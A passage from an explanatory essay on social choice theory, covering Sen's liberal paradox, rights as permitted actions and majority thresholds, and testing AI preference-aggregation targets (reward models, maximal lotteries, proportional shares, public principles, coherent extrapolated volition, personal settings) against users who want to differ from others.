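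Gibbard considered a narrower kind of right, which protects only unconditional preferences about one's own life, meaning those a person would have whatever others did. Someone who wants to wear white whatever Matt wears would have a right to white. Nora would not, because she wants blue when Matt wears white and white when he wears blue.

Rights of this kind can't form a circle by themselves, as Chung and Kogelmann prove in *Diversity and rights*. Choosing shirts illustrates the argument. In a circle, each step would move to an outcome that somebody had the right to insist on. Each step a person makes replaces their shirt with one they like better, and other people's steps never change it. Anyone who made a step would end the circle in their original shirt, so they would have to like that shirt better than itself, which is impossible.

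The proof assumes that everyone agrees on which matters are private to whom. But someone may consider playing loud music at home a private matter, while a neighbor who hears it thinks it concerns them too. Chung and Kogelmann also study rights that apply only if nobody who describes the outcomes differently would object. Even with this restriction, they construct a circle with four outcomes and four people, two of whom describe the outcomes one way and two another.

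This approach's main drawback for nonconformists is that it does not protect them at all. Of the company's 100 users, the 55 with fixed tastes would have a right to their style, but the 45 avoiders would not. The approach does not protect followers either, though people may be less likely to notice because followers are often content with whatever is common.

The approach also does not resolve the conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose two people each want to wear a blue shirt whatever the other does, but each cares even more that the other wears white. If each has the right to choose their own shirt, both wear blue, although both would prefer that they both wore white. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Peleg identifies as Gibbard's second paradox.

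Gibbard's final proposal lets people waive a right when using it would backfire on them, which makes rights compatible with the Pareto principle. But Gardner (1980), in *The strategic inconsistency of Paretian liberalism*, shows that when people report their preferences strategically, a rule combining Gibbard's condition with that principle can give a different result than it would if everyone were honest.

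### Rights as permitted actions

Another reply is that a right to choose a shirt guarantees only that nobody may stop you from choosing it. Robert Nozick suggested this view in 1974, and Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden developed it in the 1980s. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) supported it with an example in which two people have the same rankings as Nora and Matt.

Suppose neither knows what the other wants, and both play safe by avoiding the shirt that could lead to their worst outcome. Nora's worst outcome is two blue shirts, so she wears white. Matt's is wearing blue while Nora wears white, so he wears white too. Nora would have preferred to wear blue, so on Sen's definition somebody has violated her right. But she chose white herself, and nobody prevented her from wearing blue.

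If both had aimed for their best outcome instead, Nora would have worn blue and Matt white. Their preferences would have been the same, but their free choices would have led to a different result. Pattanaik and Xu point out that a rule mapping preferences to results cannot easily represent this, because it gives the same result whenever the preferences and options are the same.

Pattanaik and Xu trace the conflict to a hidden assumption in Sen's definition, that an option rejected in a choice between two must also be rejected when more options are available. If Matt is certain to wear white, Nora's right lets her reject "white, white" in favor of "blue, white". When Matt is also free to choose, her right no longer implies that "white, white" must be rejected.

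If rights are treated as permitted actions, Nora's and Matt's rights can always be respected together, but the two may never settle on what to wear. This approach also does not protect people from results that everybody dislikes. The pair in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, would freely choose two blue shirts. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, note that the approach was never meant to resolve Sen's paradox, and that versions of it reappear within the approach.

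A list of permitted actions can also miss part of what a right means. In Pattanaik and Xu's example of freedom of religion, an employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, so whether the dismissal violates the right depends on the employer's reason. Similarly, a right to dress or speak unusually gives people little protection if others can punish them for it and give another reason.

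Sen objected that someone must still decide which actions to permit. Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate this with a smoker and a nonsmoker who share a train compartment. If the train company lets the smoker smoke without asking the nonsmoker, the smoker does so and the nonsmoker leaves. If smoking requires the nonsmoker's permission, the nonsmoker refuses and both stay in clean air. The passengers' preferences are the same in both cases, so the company determines the result by assigning the rights.

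If passengers disagree about what the rights should be, the company's choice is also an aggregation problem. Suzumura and Yoshihara give conditions under which a democratic procedure can solve it. They look for rights that have a pure equilibrium for every possible set of preferences. Letting people choose their own shirts simultaneously fails that test because of pairs like Nora and Matt.

### How large a majority must be

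Voting is also a permitted action, and groups of voters can coordinate their votes. In *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, Deng, Tao and Wang (2024) study when a majority can get its way if a minority wants the opposite and nobody is sure what effects the options will have. Here "contingent" means that preferences depend on an unknown fact, not on what the crowd chooses.

In the main example, a community votes on a housing tax that could raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Each resident has a private hunch about the effect. In one case, 75% of residents expect higher rents if the tax will in fact raise them, and 50% expect higher rents even if it will lower them.

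Suppose landlords are the majority. Their best plan is to vote against the tax if they expect lower rents, and to vote for it with probability 0.8 if they expect higher rents. If the tax will raise rents, 60% of landlords vote for it, because 75% × 0.8 is 60%. If it will lower rents, 60% vote against it. Either way, 60% of landlords vote as they would if they knew the tax's effect, and no other plan guarantees a higher share.

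Tenants can respond by all voting the same way. If landlords are 80% of the community, the 60% of them who vote for the tax cast only 48% of all votes. Tenants can then defeat the tax when it would raise rents by all voting against it. The landlords would react by voting for it more often, and the tenants would switch to supporting it, so that it passes when it would lower rents. Each group keeps changing its votes in response to the other, much as Nora and Matt keep reacting to each other.

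Deng and colleagues look for a strong equilibrium, in which no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. For very large communities, they prove that majority voting has one only if the majority's share of the population is above

$$\frac{1}{2M},$$

where $M$ is the share of the majority that its best plan can guarantee for the right result. With $M = 0.6$, the majority must be larger than five sixths, or about 83%. Above that threshold, every strong equilibrium gives the majority what it would choose if it knew the truth. At or below it, there is no strong equilibrium.

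The requirement is much stricter than a Nash equilibrium. For example, if everyone votes for the tax, no single person can change the result, so nobody gains by switching alone. But the landlords could gain by switching together to votes that reflect their hunches.

A different procedure lowers the threshold slightly. It asks residents whether they are landlords or tenants, what their hunch is, and what share of "lower" hunches should count as evidence that rents will fall. It takes the median answer to the last question as a cutoff, uses the reported hunches to judge the tax's effect, and then does what the larger group would want. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the chances of a "higher" hunch when rents will rise and when they will fall, honest reporting is a strong equilibrium, up to an error that vanishes in large communities, when the majority's share is above

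$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 80%. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no procedure that treats all reports alike can do better.

Better information helps more than a better procedure. If 90% of residents had the right hunch in both cases, the threshold would be about 56% under either procedure. If everyone knew the tax's effect, any majority would be enough, even though tenants would still want the opposite of what landlords wanted.

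## The aggregation targets proposed for AI, tested one by one

Researchers and companies have proposed several targets for an AI system that serves many people at once. For each target, we check whether it can represent a wish to differ, whether a result exists, whether there is only one, and whether the procedure reaches it. We test the targets on the company's 100 users, of whom 30 always want plain writing, 25 always want ornate writing, and 45 are avoiders.

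### A reward model fitted to comparisons

Training a reward model means finding the scores $r$ that best fit people's choices under the formula

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}},$$

known as the Bradley–Terry model. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so it has no room for a wish to have what other users don't have.

Avoiders still affect the data. While everyone has plain, ornate wins 70% of comparisons, and its fitted score is 0.85 higher. While everyone has ornate, plain wins 75% and leads by 1.10. If the company pools equal amounts of data from both periods, the avoiders' clicks cancel out, and plain wins 52.5% and leads by only 0.10, the same result as if all 45 avoiders had chosen at random. If the company retrains on the latest data alone, the winner alternates between plain and ornate again.

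The company could add the share of users who have each style to the score's inputs. The model could then represent avoiders, but the best style would depend on the shares, which would themselves depend on the style the model favors, so the company would need to find a fixed point.

If each response has its own score, exactly one set of scores fits best, apart from adding the same number to all of them. This fails if the responses can be split into two groups and no response in one group ever beats a response in the other. When a best set exists, standard methods find it, but they are not guaranteed to do so when a large neural network produces the scores.

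It is less clear that the highest score should win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. The orders match because, if every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

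In their example, five people rank three colors:

| Color | Two people rank it | Three people rank it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | First | Second | 7 |
| Blue | Third | First | 6 |
| Green | Second | Third | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. The reward model therefore fails majority consistency, which requires an option to win if more than half of people put it first. It also fails Condorcet consistency, which requires an option to win if it beats every other option head to head. Without green, which nobody puts first, blue would beat red by 3 votes to 2. So the choice between red and blue depends on green, which violates Arrow's fourth condition.

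Some reward models can even rank a response below one that everyone considers worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes how this can happen when the Bradley–Terry model is used to fit scores that must be a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its length and politeness. Micha describes a different rule that respects unanimous preferences, and also majority preferences when a weighted sum can match them.

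Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend reward models in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They point out that in practice usually only one person judges each pair of responses, and they prove that the model then gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others in the data. But with one judge per pair, each "majority" is a single person's opinion. For data with several judges per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, which would make blue win in the color example.

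Reward models can also favor a compromise that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so they get the highest score, even though long or short summaries would give users more value on average.

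The result can even depend on which responses the company shows people. In another of their examples, two types of user disagree about two responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the data. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited data.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maximal lotteries avoid the failures with majorities. Draw one response from each of two lotteries and ask a random person which is better. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery wins this contest more often than it loses. In symbols, $\pi$ is maximal if

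$$\pi^{T} M \pi' \ge 0$$

for every lottery $\pi'$, where the entry $M_{ab}$ is the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$.

A two-player game shows why a maximal lottery always exists. Each player names a response, and the player whose response more people prefer collects the margin from the other. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Because the rules treat both players alike, neither can expect to come out ahead in equilibrium, so the lottery each player uses is maximal. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, note that the maximal lottery is unique if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between two options.

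Suppose 60 people rank three styles:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Plain | Ornate | Chatty |
| 25 | Ornate | Chatty | Plain |
| 20 | Chatty | Plain | Ornate |

Plain beats ornate by 10 votes, ornate beats chatty by 20, and chatty beats plain by 30. The maximal lottery picks plain with probability 1/3, ornate with probability 1/2, and chatty with probability 1/6. Plain would beat the lottery's pick by 10 votes half the time and lose to it by 30 a sixth of the time, so its average margin is zero. The other two styles also average zero against the lottery.

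*Nash learning from human feedback* is a method for training a language model whose responses would not lose on average to any other model's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it approximates a maximal lottery. But such a lottery rarely has to randomize among options. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), it picks one option with certainty exactly when that option beats every other head to head. With only two styles and no tie, the majority's style meets that condition, so the lottery always picks it.

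Like a reward model, a maximal lottery over single responses cannot represent a wish to differ. A lottery over complete outcomes can.

Randomizing does bring variety, but how much it helps an avoider depends on what the company randomizes. Suppose the odds are 50–50. On average, this many users get their wish:

| What the company does | Avoiders | Users with fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses one coin for everybody | 0 of 45 | 27.5 of 55 |
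| Tosses a separate coin for each user | 22.5 of 45 | 27.5 of 55 |
| Assigns 50 users to each style | 45 of 45 | 55 of 55 |

A single coin gives everyone the same style, so avoiders never get what they want. A language model usually draws a new response for each request, which is closer to flipping separate coins. That helps some avoiders but also gives many people with fixed tastes the wrong style. Only an assignment uses what the company knows about each user.

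### Reaching a maximal lottery with an urn

Brandl and Brandt describe a simple way to approximate a maximal lottery. An urn holds balls, each labeled with an option. In each round, a random voter chooses between two balls drawn from the urn. The winner is the decision for that round, and the losing ball gets the winner's label. Both balls then go back in the urn. Occasionally, a random ball gets a randomly chosen label, so that no option disappears forever.

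Over many rounds, the share of decisions that go to each option approaches a maximal lottery, but the urn itself may never settle. When most of the 60 people's balls are labeled "plain", chatty wins most contests and spreads. Ornate balls then replace chatty ones, and plain balls replace ornate ones.

*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urn with a neural network that takes information about the user as input. Users with the same input share a lottery, and other users can get a different one. Because the network's output can cycle as the urn does, Heymann trains a second network on the average of the first one's outputs.

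The experiments are small, with users and options as points on a plane and each user preferring the closest option. In five runs, the second network won 50% of comparisons against the exact maximal lotteries, which is the best possible result. It won between 62% and 78% against the options the Borda count would pick.

The urn also has an advantage with avoiders. Suppose its balls are labelled "plain" or "ornate", and avoiders can see which label is rarer. If 75 of the 100 users pick plain over ornate when plain is rarer, but only 30 do when it is more common, the rarer label spreads and the urn stays close to an even split. Unlike the company's poll, the urn changes at most one label at a time, so it can't overshoot by much. If the avoiders saw only an old count of the labels, though, the split could begin to swing back and forth.

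### Shares in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to giving everything to a narrow majority. If support for one option rises from just under half to just over half, both a reward model and Nash learning can switch completely from one option to the other. Kim and colleagues want each option's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. For the 60 people, the two approaches give different results:

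| Style | Maximal lottery | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33% | 25% |
| Ornate | 50% | 42% |
| Chatty | 17% | 33% |

Maximal lotteries can also respond strangely to changes in support. If five of the 15 people who rank chatty last moved it to first place, chatty's chance would stay at one sixth, but ornate's would rise from one half to two thirds. Kim and colleagues note that extra support can even lower an option's chance.

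The simplest proportional rule picks a random person and uses that person's favorite. But the totals from pairwise comparisons do not always show how many people like each option best. Suppose half of a group ranks three styles plain, ornate, chatty, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison is a tie, and half the group likes plain best. In a second group, half the people rank the styles ornate, plain, chatty, and the rest rank them in reverse. Every comparison is again a tie, but nobody likes plain best. No method that uses only the pairwise totals can tell the two groups apart.

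The comparisons do limit how many people can favor each style. Everyone whose favorite is plain prefers it to both other styles, so the number of such people can't exceed plain's support in its worst comparison. For the 60 people, the limits are 15 for plain, 25 for ornate and 20 for chatty. These add up to 60, so in this case each limit is the true number. Kim and colleagues use the range of shares consistent with the data to build a rule that guarantees each group some influence in proportion to its size. The rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

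Like a reward model, a proportional rule can't represent a wish to differ, but it can settle more easily when people react to the mix of answers. Suppose the 45 avoiders react mildly, so that when a share $p$ of answers is plain, each picks plain with probability $1 - p$. Support for plain is then $0.75 - 0.45p$. If the company makes that the new share and repeats the process, the share settles at about 52%. Under a majority rule, either all answers are plain or none are, and the same reactions keep switching the result.

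Ordinary training can have a similar effect, because it usually penalizes a language model for moving away from its original behavior. Shirali and colleagues give the formula for the best model under such a penalty. Suppose the original model writes in both styles equally often and ornate wins 70% of comparisons. The trained model then writes in the ornate style 70% of the time if the penalty has strength 1, but more than 99.9% of the time if the strength is 0.1, which is almost the same as picking the winner.

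### A weighted sum over complete outcomes

A group can instead give each person's utilities a weight, add them up, and choose the complete outcome with the highest total. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a single model for everyone has a well-defined goal only if that goal is a weighted sum. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's utilities, so adding the same number to all of one person's utilities should not change the group's choice.

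Other rules fail this test. Suppose Ann gives plain a 3 and ornate a 1, while Bob gives plain a 0 and ornate a 1. A rule that helps whoever is worst off picks ornate, because its lowest score is 1 and plain's is 0. If we add 10 to both of Bob's scores, his preferences are the same, but the rule now picks plain. Plain has the higher sum by one point either way.

Anonymous comparisons may not be enough to learn which option has the higher sum. Suppose that across many of them, people pick plain 60% of the time. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers plain, which gives plain the higher total. Or perhaps two thirds of people pick plain nine times in ten, and the other third pick it only once in a thousand. The formula then gives that third such strong preferences that ornate has the higher total. The anonymous data look the same in both cases.

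Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of anonymous data solves this problem in general. Even knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person helps. A separate reward model for each type of user would help more, but it would take more compute to train and more storage.

These results are about single responses. To include avoiders, the group has to score complete outcomes, such as "Ann has ornate, along with 49 other users". A finite list of outcomes always has at least one with the highest total, however strange people's preferences are, and it may have many. If each of the 100 users counts equally and cares only about getting their wish, the more than three trillion equilibria all share the highest total, and the company can pick any of them.

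The best outcome may still not last, as the earlier group with one follower and 44 avoiders shows. Its highest total is 99, with 50 users on each style and only the follower disappointed. If the follower switches to the other style, which 20 avoiders use, that style becomes the majority. The follower is now satisfied, but the 20 avoiders are not, and the total drops to 80. The company can keep the total at 99 only if it prevents the follower from switching.

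The total also depends on how the group measures utility. Suppose it scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Ann prefers plain to ornate and Bob prefers ornate to plain, so the two styles tie at one point each. Then the group adds a chatty style, which Ann hates and Bob places halfway between the other two. Ann's scores are now 1 for plain, 0.5 for ornate and 0 for chatty. Ornate wins with 1.5 points to plain's 1 and chatty's 0.5, although neither person has changed their mind about plain or ornate.

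### Principles chosen by the public

People can vote on general principles for an AI system to follow instead of choosing between responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on such principles, then trained a model on the result.

This suits avoiders better than a vote on styles, because an avoider can support the principle "let each user choose a style" whether or not it is popular. All 100 users could vote for it, and unless one of them was a spoiler, none would have a reason to change their mind when it won.

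But avoiders benefit only if the ballot includes a principle of that kind. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model it had told to apply the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

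These rankings can't show who wants to differ, because people ranked the responses without considering what other users would get. OpenAI lists judging responses in isolation as a limitation. It also says that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

The exercise was advisory. Researchers and AI models turned the rankings and people's explanations into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal review then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants about the final wording. The review also considered risks that a person judging a single response would not see, such as mass manipulation. Catching such risks is a good reason for a review, but the result then depends on the reviewers as well as the public.

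OpenAI has said that it is still investing in such exercises. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the document around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company still writes the document itself, but that the update drops much of the detailed guidance on style. This leaves fewer questions about style for the public to settle as a group.

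Anthropic set the current principles for its Claude models without a public vote. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents them as the company's own vision, and *Claude’s Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, with contributing to the text. Contributors can raise points that a ballot would miss, but this process has no aggregation rule that others could check.

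When people do vote, each yes-or-no question has a result, as long as the rules cover ties. But the results may combine badly, as when the votes on three assistants produced the outcome that everyone liked least. They also depend on who takes part. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), simulated juries based on data from real people judge an AI system's responses. Both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially, especially when the jurors disagreed.

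### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions, rather than what they say they want now. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew, so in this sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extends the idea to what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

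A strong, clear wish of 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%, so agreement here is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer, or shut down safely rather than guess.

One source of trouble is what Yudkowsky calls muddle. His example is a person who doesn't want a banana when they get one but complains when they don't. A spoiler is muddled in the same way about group decisions. An avoider only looks muddled, and an AI that extrapolated wishes about complete outcomes could take their wish into account.

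The AI might still choose not to act on the majority's preference. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example in which people agree that they don't want a rogue AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. An AI that follows the proposal should protect them from the rogue AI and leave the toppings alone. It would probably treat writing styles the same way and let users choose for themselves.

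A common objection is that what people would want depends on who else is included. For example, three people who follow the crowd and currently prefer plain might all settle on plain if they grew up further together. If the group also included four people who want ornate regardless, the three would come to want ornate too, and all seven would agree. An AI that extrapolated the two groups separately and then held a vote would instead find a 4 to 3 split in favor of ornate.

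This is part of the design, because Yudkowsky argues that a person extrapolated alone would be unrealistic and that growing up with others makes people kinder. But the AI then has to find wishes for each person that are consistent with everyone else's. If people's wishes respond smoothly to one another, Brouwer's theorem can guarantee at least one consistent combination, but not that there is only one. A group of followers could have grown up to favor either style. Yudkowsky would have the AI keep both possibilities open when it can't predict which one people would reach. That avoids an arbitrary choice but gives the AI less guidance.

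Arbital proposes to include everyone now alive. If these people care about animals or the dead, their wishes will protect those groups too. The main argument for this boundary is that it is simple and people with different views could agree on it in advance. A commenter replies that the boundary is not obvious to everyone, since the rich could ask for weights based on influence and parents could ask for weights for future generations.

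A few hostile people could also have too much power. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a problem in one way of reaching agreement, in which people bargain and a random person becomes dictator if they fail. Suppose 1% of people want to do the opposite of what everyone else wants. If one of them ruled, it would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. The value of failed bargaining to the others is then

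$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01,$$

which is worse than getting nothing. The hostile 1% could therefore demand every resource in return for doing no harm, and the others would do better to accept. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining should not start from a random dictator.

Arbital suggests a safeguard for the related case where most people turn out to be selfish. Those who built the AI would get one yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. If their extrapolated wishes rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others' welfare if given power. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences, except that it happens only after the first result is rejected.

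The proposal also needs some way to add up wishes of different strengths. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Arrow's theorem rules out a fair way to do this. Commenters replied that Harsanyi's theorem is more relevant, because the AI could add up utilities instead of just combining rankings, but they disagreed about how to choose the units. If the AI rescales people's utilities, an option that nobody picks can change the result, as the chatty option did. If it doesn't, one person with enormous utilities can outweigh everyone else.

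Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation. Arbital calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at building a powerful AI, and says a project should consider it only if its developers are extremely confident they can align an AI to complicated goals.

### Personal settings for each user

An AI company could also let each user choose instead of looking for a shared answer. OpenAI says one set of behaviors will probably never suit everyone, and offers personalization alongside its defaults. It also suggests future work could produce several defaults that reflect different values.

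This solves the problem for the 55 users with fixed tastes, because each can have the style they want whatever others choose. Only limits that apply to everyone, such as safety rules, have to be aggregated.

The 45 avoiders are again playing a crowd-avoidance game. It settles if they switch one at a time, but may not if they all react to the same news. The company could prevent overshooting by letting each avoider choose "whichever style is rarer" as a setting and then assigning the styles itself.

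The same problem arises when the options are scarce. Assistants that each pick a restaurant to suit their own user's tastes can still send too many people to the same place. A personal reward model doesn't prevent this, because it scores each restaurant without taking into account where the other assistants are sending people. Personalization can also produce less variety than users expect, because copies of one model asked to name something unusual often name the same thing, as the experiments with language models showed.

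How much this matters depends on how many people want something distinct. The figure of 45 in 100 is only an illustration, and the public exercises provide no estimate. OpenAI's participants did not consider what other users would get. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a much larger study from March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users explained how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), they came from 159 countries, and many wanted more time for life outside work. That wish doesn't depend on what other users have, but it doesn't show how many of the respondents are avoiders.

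A company could easily run a direct test by showing people the same response twice, once with a note that most users get something similar and once with a note that few do, and seeing whether their ratings change. It would then have to check whether people who rate the rare version higher want to be different or just assume that rare responses are better.

The targets compare as follows:

| Target | Can it represent a wish to differ? | Does a result exist? | Is it unique? | Does the procedure reach it? |
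|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for single responses | No | Yes, except when one group of responses never beats another | Yes, apart from tied scores | Usually, but repeated retraining can swing |
| Maximal lottery over single responses | No | Yes | Yes, with an odd number of voters and no indifference | The urn does on average, though its contents may circle |
| Proportional shares of single responses | No | Yes | Yes, but comparisons may not reveal the shares | Yes, if people react mildly |
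| Weighted sum over complete outcomes | Yes | Yes, if the list of outcomes is finite | Often not | Yes, if the chooser knows people's utilities and can stop them from switching |
| Principles chosen by the public | Yes, if the ballot allows it | Yes for each question, but the answers may conflict | Depends on the voters and the voting rule | Yes for a single vote, if the company adopts the result |
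| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yes, in principle | Unknown | Unknown, and it depends on who is included | No known procedure |
| Personal settings | Yes | Yes, but possibly only in mixed choices | Often not | Yes for fixed tastes, and for avoiders who switch one at a time |
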